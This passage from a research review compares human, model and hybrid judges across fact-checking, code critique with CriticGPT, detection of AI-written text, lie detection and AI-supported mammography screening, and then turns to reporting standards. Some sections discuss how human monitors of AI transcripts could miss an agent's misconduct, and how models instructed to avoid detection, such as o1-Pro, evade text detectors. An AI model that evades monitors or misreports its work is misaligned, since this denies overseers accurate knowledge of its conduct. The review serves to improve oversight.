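Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest accuracy on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. Some of the 1.6 points is therefore probably luck, but it is unlikely that all of it is. Routing beat the model over a range of thresholds up to 0.74, and the same threshold worked with new human ratings in the later wave, when the total reached 90.3%. The later wave is only a partial test, because it used the same sentences and model verdicts.

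### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tried to help people judge the routed sentences more accurately by showing them some of the model's work. This was a hard test of assistance, because the model was less accurate than the people it was helping. Nine groups each saw a different selection from the model's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and a tenth worked unaided. Individuals in the unaided group were right 67.3% of the time.

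Only one kind of help made a statistically significant difference. People who saw the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (*p* = 0.023). With nine comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 19% of the time if the tests were independent, so this finding alone is not very secure.

The breakdown by whether the model was right is more informative.

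| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from that group's overall score of 69.8%. Those people seem to have been deferring to the model, since they did slightly better than unaided people overall but far worse when the model was wrong. People who saw only the evidence did better than unaided people when the model was right and no worse when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing outputs from the model, a kind of one-round debate, had no significant effect on their scores. Jain and colleagues suspect that there was too much text to read.

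The evidence-only condition was repeated with a larger group to get enough ratings for a panel vote. This panel was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the total to 91.3%. The paper's main comparison is between that total and the 89.3% from unassisted routing. But the 89.3% came from the first wave, when people were new to the task, while everyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the assisted one. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of evidence and practice.

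The later wave separated the effects of practice and assistance, because practised people worked with and without assistance at the same time. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy with unassisted panels and 90.5% with panels shown the evidence, so the evidence now gave almost no benefit. Showing people everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, now lowered individuals' accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and overall accuracy fell to 88.9%.

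Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity changes over time and that assistance has to change as raters improve. That is a fair reading, although the evidence may never have helped as much as the 91.3% suggested. The case for routing is stronger than the case for assistance, because routing beat the model in both waves. Even when the panels had the harmful assistance, the total was more than a percentage point above the model's 87.7%.

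### Deleting a model's false alarms

A hybrid judge of code can improve on the model alone by making fewer false claims, even if it finds no more bugs. The main example involves OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python programming experience. The contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

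To get cases with known answers, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and then because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The number of problems in a review depends partly on the reviewer's threshold for reporting one, so some of the models' lead came from a lower threshold.

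The models had some other advantages. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and its standard set-up searched through 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the best score, while each person wrote one review. However, the contractors who inserted the bugs were told to choose ones that a model critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these reviewers were representative of those who produced ChatGPT's training data. The comparison is therefore useful for judging OpenAI's choice of reviewers, but it is a poor guide to what programmers can do.

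In the hybrid, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and much more thorough than people alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people alone. Their editing helps explain these results. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which can remove false alarms but cannot find more bugs, and seldom added their own.

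A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs but also invents more, just as a judge with a lower threshold would. A team with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT might therefore only be matching a more cautious CriticGPT, which would not show complementarity. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by varying the length of the model's critiques, which traced out a curve much like an ROC curve. The teams did better than any point on it. This is stronger evidence for the hybrid than a comparison with one version of the model, but a person had already caught each of these bugs once, so they were easier for people to find.

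The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are hard to compare because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some people may have deferred to a persuasive critique.

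### A routing rule tested on new people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) addressed one weakness of the DeepMind experiment by choosing their routing rule with one group of people and testing it on another. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The model, GPT-4o, had no web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities before showing them to anyone.

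In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the model's probability for every statement and were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the model would have scored 73.3%, a near-tie like the one in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. But the difference between people and the model varied widely with the model's probability. When the model gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it.

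Under the resulting rule, the model decided statements to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and the rest went to people, who also saw the model's probability. The researchers predicted that this would score 75.1%, and that hiding the probability from people and using a slightly narrower range would score 74.8%. They then tested these two arrangements and three others with about 2,000 new participants.

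| Arrangement | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the model's probability | 72.3% |
| Model alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, people do not see the probability | 74.7% |
| Routing, people see the probability | 74.9% |

Routing beat the model alone by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain close to what the first stage had predicted. Also showing people the model's probability added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The practised raters at DeepMind had gained the same negligible amount from evidence. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the probability added 3.4 points. Testing assistance without routing may therefore show a benefit that mostly disappears once the model handles the cases where its confidence is high.

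People also put in less effort when the model gave a confident rating. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements that the model rated certainly true than on those it rated 50%. Some of this reduction is reasonable, because such statements tend to be easier for people too. The second stage measured the effect of seeing the model's probability more cleanly, because the same people judged some statements with it and others without it. Seeing the probability cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and by about seven seconds where the probability was above 75%.

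The lost effort did little harm in this experiment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own information became noticeably worse only on statements that the model rated probably false. Overconfidence was a much larger problem, because people trusted their own findings too much, though they gave the model's probability nearly the right weight. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the model's probability would have added 0.1.

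Recchia and colleagues' participants had the opposite problem, growing more confident in a model that was wrong. People can therefore score about the same as if they had always deferred to the model, either because they overrule it too often or because they catch too few of its mistakes. These problems have different remedies, so experimenters have to report separately how often people overruled the model's right answers and its wrong ones.

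In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how routing would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best rule would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain from routing would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4.

No one has tested the estimated gain of 0.4 with people. The estimate assumes that people would do as well on statements Sol rates 50% as they did on statements GPT-4o rated 50%. Sol is a much stronger model, so the statements it rates 50% are probably harder for people too, which would make the gain even smaller. Some of these statements may also have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the reference label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

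## Detection studies: machine-written text, lies and medical screening

Experimenters who study detection usually know the right answers. They know which articles a machine wrote and which speakers lied, and in cancer screening a biopsy or a later diagnosis settles most cases. Cancer screening has also been studied in large trials in everyday practice, where few of the people screened have cancer. The experiments on debate and fact-checking include no such trials.

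### Frequent AI users against automatic detectors

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) that accuracy in recognising machine-written articles depends heavily on who is judging. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Judges read the 300 articles in five batches of 60, each half human and half machine-written. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine half of the first three batches, and the researchers also ran the machine-written articles in one of those batches through a paraphraser. OpenAI's newer o1-Pro wrote the machine half of the last two, with instructions to disguise its style in the fifth.

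On the first batch, four people with little experience of writing with AI flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones. They did about as well as guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used AI for writing or editing, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles and 3.3% of the human-written ones. Over all five batches, the experts' majority vote was wrong on one article.

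| Judge | Machine-written articles flagged (of 150) | Human articles flagged (of 150) | Correct verdicts (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five experts | 149 | 0 | 299 |
| Pangram, version trained on disguised text | 149 | 4 | 295 |
| Pangram, standard version | 147 | 3 | 294 |
| Best single expert | 140 | 2 | 288 |
| GPTZero | 126 | 1 | 275 |
| Average single expert | 130 | 8 | 272 |
| GPT-4o with a guide to the experts' clues | 117 | 15 | 252 |
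| Binoculars, accuracy threshold | 100 | 2 | 248 |
| Weakest single expert | 89 | 3 | 236 |
| Binoculars, low-false-alarm threshold | 60 | 0 | 210 |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and Binoculars is free. (The counts add up the results of the five batches. For GPTZero and GPT-4o, the paper's own totals differ slightly.)

The five experts do not represent frequent users in general. Russell and colleagues first tested five people and noticed that the one who edited AI-written text every day did almost perfectly. They then gave ten freelancers with a similar background a screening test of five hard articles, which at most two of the original five people had judged correctly. Five freelancers passed, and four of those then got at least 90% of the first batch right. These four and the original editor became the expert group, so it contains five of the eleven frequent users tested.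 The other six may also be good detectors. Five of them failed only a short test of unusually hard articles, so their ability on ordinary articles is unknown. The evidence shows that *some* people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing are excellent detectors, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

The experts were selected by their scores on the first batch, which inflates those scores. Selection cannot explain their results on the other 240 articles, which they had never seen. On those, the average expert flagged 85.5% of the machine-written articles and 6.2% of the human-written ones, and the panel made only one mistake.

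One expert passed the entrance test with the minimum score, 54 out of 60, but later caught only 5 of o1-Pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of its 30 disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Their overall hit rate was 59.3%. A publisher who hires a single frequent user risks getting someone this inaccurate.

The panel stayed accurate despite that failure because the other four experts were rarely wrong about the same articles. The average expert was right 90.7% of the time and the panel 99.7%. Five judges with that average accuracy and independent mistakes would reach 99.3% by voting, so voting helped these experts about as much as it would if their mistakes were independent. The practised raters in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment got only about a third of the gain expected from independent mistakes. The experts probably did better because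 they looked for different things. One noticed that most of GPT-4o's articles mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah, while another paid attention to whether the quotations sounded natural.

Each detector gave one verdict per article. Individually, both versions of Pangram did better than every expert, and GPTZero did about as well as the average expert. The better version of Pangram made five mistakes and the expert panel made one, all on different articles. Two equally good judges would split six mistakes at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. So the panel of selected experts matched the best detector and beat the others. This is close to what Russell and colleagues conclude, but saying that experts beat detectors would be too strong. The panel was also expensive, at about $2.82 per reading, or $14 for five votes on one article.

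The detector Binoculars shows how much a hit rate can depend on the threshold. It measures how predictable a text is to two language models, and it has two preset thresholds, one meant for accuracy and the other for avoiding false alarms. It caught 66.7% of the machine-written articles at the accuracy threshold and 40.0% at the stricter one. Its discrimination barely differed, with a d′ of about 2.6 and 2.5 after a correction for the absence of false alarms at the stricter threshold. Someone comparing a rival detector with Binoculars could therefore truthfully quote either hit rate. Russell and colleagues had to set a threshold themselves for two other detectors, and they chose one that gave false alarms on two of 40 human articles (5%). Because that choice rested on only two articles, the threshold could easily have been quite different.

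GPT-4o, using a guidebook that the researchers had compiled from the experts' explanations, was the closest thing to an ordinary model judge in this experiment. It caught nearly every machine-written article in the first four batches but only one of the 30 in the last. The last batch was especially hard for GPT-4o because o1-Pro had received the same guidebook as a list of habits to avoid. It was also hard for the experts, since the guidebook contained their own clues, but four of them still caught at least 26 of the 30.

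### What zero false alarms leaves open

The panel flagged none of the 150 human articles. A panel that wrongly flags 2% of human articles in the long run would still flag none of 150 about 5% of the time, so the experiment cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 2%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% would matter when machine-written articles are uncommon. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions and 5% are machine-written. The panel would correctly flag about 50 articles, but it would also flag 19 human ones, so about 72% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of the submissions were machine-written, 33% of its flags would be right. The 2% rate is the pessimistic end of what the data allow, but an editor who plans to accuse somebody needs to consider it. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the panel would have to judge about 3,000 human articles without a false alarm, which would cost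 about $42,000 at the same pay.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who wrote the human texts. Russell and colleagues used professional journalism. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. Schnell warns that these were 2023 detectors and that the result may not hold for current ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the maker of Turnitin, a widely used commercial detector, claims a false-alarm rate below 1% per document. If 5% of texts are machine-written, a detector that catches all of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate would still be wrong in about one of every six flags.

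### Newer writers and ordinary readers

No one appears to have retested selected frequent users on the much stronger models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they would still do as well. The evidence on ordinary readers is still discouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions, some of them AI-written, and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites an experiment on text by GPT-3, an older model, in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

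Knowing the subject seems to help people little in detecting AI-written text. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a test by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. It also includes a test in which eight spine surgeons and surgical fellows could not tell which applicants' personal statements were AI-written, though that sample is too small to show much about surgeons. These results don't contradict Russell and colleagues' findings, because their experts' advantage came from experience with AI writing.

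Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to a chatbot, and warned half of them that a detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges looked at pairs of pieces and picked the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. This figure measures the effect of the warning rather than detection accuracy, because both writers had the chatbot and neither choice was correct. The effect is uncertain because the statistical test treats 1,999 choices as independent (p = 0.0002), although they concern only 21 writers. Two or three naturally lively writers in the warned group might have been enough to produce the difference.

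### Lies and the habit of believing

The standard figure for human lie detection comes from a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which pooled the verdicts of about 24,000 people. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. People tend to believe what they hear, which researchers call truth bias. They are also poor at telling lies from truths, as the two rates give a d′ of only 0.2.

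Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that police officers and other professionals do no better than laypeople, but that people who use evidence-based methods, such as scoring a statement for detail, can reach around 70% accuracy. Some of those methods need a one-to-one interview and others need someone to score each transcript, so they take a lot of work. A model that scored 60% would do better than the usual human average but worse than people using a good method.

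Language models have often been even more likely than people to accept statements as true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which chatbots judged almost every statement to be true, even when prompted to be suspicious. The prompt had more effect in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025). With a simple prompt, four small models leaned towards "truthful" and generally did worse than classifiers built for the task. Asking small models to reason step by step pushed them towards "deceptive". Larger models, including GPT-4o, leaned towards "truthful" whatever the prompt. The researchers suspect that models judge whether a statement is plausible rather than whether its author is sincere.

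Because judges in this field are so poor at telling lies from truths, the share of lies in the test can determine which judge scores best. The table compares the average person with a judge that believes everything and with a hypothetical suspicious judge that flags 77% of lies and 70% of truths. The suspicious judge has almost the same d′ as the average person.

| Share of statements that are lies | Average person | Judge that believes everything | Suspicious judge |
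|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10.0% | 72.3% |

Each judge comes first in one row of the table, although none is much good at detecting lies. People overtake the model that believes everything once lies make up more than about 45% of the test. They would beat it by four points in a test with half lies and half truths, which many experimenters use, but the model would win by 30 points if only one statement in ten were a lie. The table assumes that people do not become more or less suspicious as the mix changes.

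These results are only a loose guide to judging AI systems. Someone who reads a stranger's statement has little to go on except its wording, but when an AI agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, a judge can often check the record of what it did.

### Radiologists in the laboratory and in the clinic

In breast cancer screening, radiologists examine X-ray images called mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Usually fewer than one in 100 of the women screened has cancer. Researchers have compared radiologists with AI in two ways. In a reader study, radiologists judge a set of old mammograms outside their normal work, and the set usually contains far more cancers than a clinic would see. In a historic cohort study, the AI judges past mammograms and researchers compare its verdicts with the radiologists' verdicts at the time.

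*Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and colleagues, 2023) pooled 16 studies covering 1.1 million examinations. In six reader studies of ordinary digital mammograms, the AI's average AUC was significantly higher than the radiologists' (0.87 against 0.81). In the historic cohorts, the radiologists' AUC was higher (0.96 against 0.89), but not significantly. The radiologists' AUC was 0.15 higher in real practice than in the reader studies, while the AI's hardly changed.

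Part of the explanation may be that radiologists perform worse in the laboratory than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they or their colleagues had already judged in the clinic. They had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. Radiologists also seem to have a lower threshold for recalling patients in the laboratory. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the test cases, whereas Australian practice is to recall about 10% of women at their first screening. The readers knew that no patient would be recalled unnecessarily, may have expected many cancers, and lacked the earlier images and medical histories they normally use.

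But historic cohorts also favour radiologists, because the radiologists' decisions helped produce the reference labels. When they recalled a woman with cancer, she had further tests, so her cancer went into the records. If the AI would have recalled a woman but the radiologists did not, her cancer counts only if it was found later.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, using 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the first readers' average false-alarm rate. The AI caught 1,273 of the 2,033 cancers, nearly as many as the first readers' 1,291, but the mix of cancers differed. The first readers caught more of the cancers that the screening programme had detected (1,252 to 1,156), but this comparison favours them because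 their own verdicts had often helped to detect those cancers. The AI caught more interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings after the programme had passed the woman (117 to 39). That comparison favours the AI, since the human process had by definition failed in these cases. The total is fairer than either part, and the difference between the parts suggests that the AI and the radiologists might do well together.

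### When only one case in a hundred is a cancer

Earlier evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare came from laboratory search tasks. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment.

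The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% versus 27%), as a higher threshold for reporting cancer would predict, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A higher threshold probably explains only part of the extra misses. Under the usual assumption of normal curves, a threshold that cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to about 17%. The rest could be chance, since the clinic test had only 50 cancers, each read by one radiologist. Or the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from other cases in the clinic, where they had ordinary work to get through. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but argue that motivation is an unlikely cause,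 because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

This result conflicts with *The "laboratory" effect*, in which radiologists did better in the clinic. The choice of cancers may explain some of the difference. If many of the cancers in the 2008 test were known only because radiologists had caught them in the clinic, their clinical scores were bound to be high. Evans and colleagues deliberately included some cancers that an earlier reading had missed, and they knew every answer before the clinic saw the case. Their design is better for measuring misses, but they ran only one small study at one hospital.

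People also miss more targets when targets are only moderately rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory search experiment, people missed 16% of targets when 10% of the trials had one, more than twice the share they missed when half the trials did. An experimenter who cannot run a test with 1% bad cases could therefore still learn something from one with 10%.

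A case's position in the day's work also affects how radiologists judge it. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian readings and found that both correct recalls and false alarms became less common later in a batch. Radiologists would produce this pattern if they raised their threshold for recall as the batch went on, as factory inspectors do when looking for defects.

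### Randomised trials of AI-supported screening

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because both groups of women go through real screening and researchers follow them up in the same way. The largest such trial with final results, MASAI in Sweden, assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported arm was a hybrid judge with a routing rule based on the score, from 1 to 10, that the AI gave each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings as they read.

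The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the hybrid found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the two radiologists, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final outcome.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
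|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Because the false-alarm rates are equal, a lower threshold cannot explain the hybrid's higher hit rate. Most of the experiments on AI outputs lack this kind of comparison.

The benefit to patients is less clear than the improvement in hit rate. Screening is meant to prevent interval cancers, but the trial showed only that the hybrid was not appreciably worse at this. The 12% reduction could be chance (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The hybrid found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, or 0.6 fewer at the favourable end of the interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within the two years. Finding them sooner may have helped some women,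 but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Both kinds raise the hit rate, which researchers calculate from the cancers that screening found and the interval cancers it missed.

MASAI also had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the same review, comes closer because it also tested the AI alone. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. The trial established that neither arrangement was appreciably worse than two radiologists, but not that either was better.

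Other studies in practice found similar results. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 463,094 German women, reports 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The German study is weaker evidence because radiologists chose when to use the AI and may have used it on different sorts of cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM because they were designed to answer different questions.

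England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It has no results yet. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the results of another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI picked out women who seemed to be at high risk although radiologists had passed their mammograms. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI was selecting women for a better test, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it reads mammograms.

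### Problems that appear only in use

Even an AI that reads images accurately can miss cancers in screening because it doesn't assess every image. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, an old coding error kept 29.1% of women's images from reaching the AI. The AI excluded 10.4% of the examinations it did receive because they fell outside its criteria, so it assessed only about 63% of the women in the study. With that coverage, an AI that caught 80% of cancers in the images it read would catch only about half of all cancers. Even so, the AI's support led to 11 diagnoses beyond the 106 from routine screening.

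Thresholds can also fail to carry over. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system had a hit rate of 54.1% on past British mammograms, against 43.7% for the first reader, with slightly more false alarms. When the researchers ran it at 12 live sites, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. (These hit rates look poor beside MASAI's mainly because the researchers counted cancers over 39 months, including some that nobody could have seen on the original image. A different follow-up period changes every judge's hit rate.)

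A software update can also change a hybrid. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find, giving its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. It did not give that score to any more of the interval cancers.

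### From mammograms to AI outputs

Like radiologists, people who monitor AI systems look through mostly harmless cases for a few serious ones. If rarity affected them as strongly as it affected the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study, a balanced test would overstate their hit rate by 18 points. No study here measured the effect in people monitoring AI systems. Reading a transcript is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, which might weaken the effect, but it is also more tedious, which might strengthen it.

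Developers could find out by copying Evans and colleagues' method and planting transcripts with known faults among the ones reviewers normally read. This would be easier than in the hospital, where the researchers had to invent patient records and keep the test cases out of the official reports. The planted faults would still have to resemble real ones.

Measuring what reviewers miss in real cases would be harder. A missed cancer usually grows until somebody diagnoses it, so MASAI could count interval cancers. If reviewers miss an AI agent's misconduct, it may never be discovered, so finding few cases later would be weaker evidence that the reviewers had caught nearly everything.

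Writers and AI systems can also adapt to avoid detection, whereas cancers do not change their appearance in response to screening. At its accuracy threshold, Binoculars detected 22 of 30 ordinary articles by o1-Pro, but only 2 of the 30 that o1-Pro wrote under instructions to avoid detection. A hit rate measured in a mammography trial may therefore hold for years, while one measured on an AI system's outputs may no longer hold once the model or prompt changes.

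## Reporting standards and a worked design for a fair comparison

If researchers publish enough detail, readers can correct for many of the choices that favour one judge over another. Methodologists have drawn up several lists of what to publish, partly in response to claims that machines had outperformed people.

### "Superhuman" reading scores

By 2023, AI systems had passed the human scores on several popular tests of language understanding. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where these scores came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, the best systems beat people on six. The systems had answered every test question, but on most tasks people had answered only 100. On a task with yes/no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human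 score has a standard error of about three points, nearly as large as the lead.

Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for one task. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but one was an average of individual scores. The answer keys also contained mistakes. According to one passage, shower gel is a good substitute for shampoo, but the key listed "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad.

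Tedeschi and colleagues found no good support for the claims of superhuman performance or for the opposite claim. The systems they examined are long out of date, but their advice still applies. They recommended training and paying people properly, describing who they were, and publishing every individual answer so that others could recalculate the human score.

Other reviews found similar gaps. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim, based on a single human annotator, that software had surpassed people at classifying images. They ask researchers to run a pilot, give people and software the same cases and report how much people differ from one another. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most of the benchmarks did not report statistical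 significance.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between what a person or machine knows (competence) and how they behave in a particular test (performance). For example, babies apparently expect things to fall, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float, but their clumsiness hides this when they drop their toys.

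Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. As an example of the second, image-recognition software that had to pick from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". This looked like proof that it didn't see the way people do, but when researchers gave people the same restriction, they tended to choose the software's label too. Fairer conditions don't always remove a difference. Several image-recognition networks could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no unfairness in the test that would explain the failure.

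*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. For judges, the distinction matches the earlier one between capability and usefulness in a particular job. Only a test of capability has to remove obstacles such as a log that the software has cut short.

### What a reader needs to know

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Most of it applies equally well to comparisons of judges. Under this standard, a report should give the number of people who took the test, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also state how long they had, how long they took, what tools they could use, how the researchers motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's. If a model does the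 grading, the report should name it and give the number of samples it took per answer and its agreement with human graders. Every score needs a measure of uncertainty.

Under STREAM, developers should also say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they committed to this before seeing the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025, and none of the reports did this.

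Small differences in format can also mislead. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one answer to pick per question. On the harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they added human scores from other sources to the results in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had none. For the virology test, they disclose in a caption that the human score came from the harder version and Gemini's from the easier one.

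STREAM covers only reporting quality, so a badly designed study could meet every requirement. A newer template, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), also covers how the choice of models and set-up could affect a ranking.

### Ordinary adults or experts

The standards leave open which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the result would be a percentile, such as "better than 80% of adults". This leaves researchers less room to choose a weak group of people and present them as representative of humans in general.

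McCaslin and colleagues argue that expert performance is often the most informative comparison in their field, because people commonly treat it as the standard for high competence. A broad sample of adults is a poor baseline for specialised work. If fewer than one adult in 100 can read the code, a model could beat 99% of adults and still be worse than everyone qualified for the job. High percentiles are also hard to measure, since a random sample of 100 adults has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%.

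The two proposals serve different purposes. Burnell and colleagues want to measure progress towards general intelligence, and they say anyone deploying a system also has to test it on the work it will do.

| Claim | People to test |
|---|---|
| The model judges better than most adults | A representative sample of adults |
| The model can replace a company's reviewers | Those reviewers, or people the company could hire, in normal working conditions |
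| The model judges as well as experts | Specialists in the subject, with enough time, tools and pay to do their best |
| The model judges better than any human | The best specialists, chosen by their results on separate cases |

Crowd workers are neither a representative sample of adults nor specialists, so they fit none of these claims unless the company would use them in practice.

### A study of agents' reports

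Suppose a company's coding agent works alone for hours and then reports what it did. The company wants to know whether developers, a model or a combination should check these reports.

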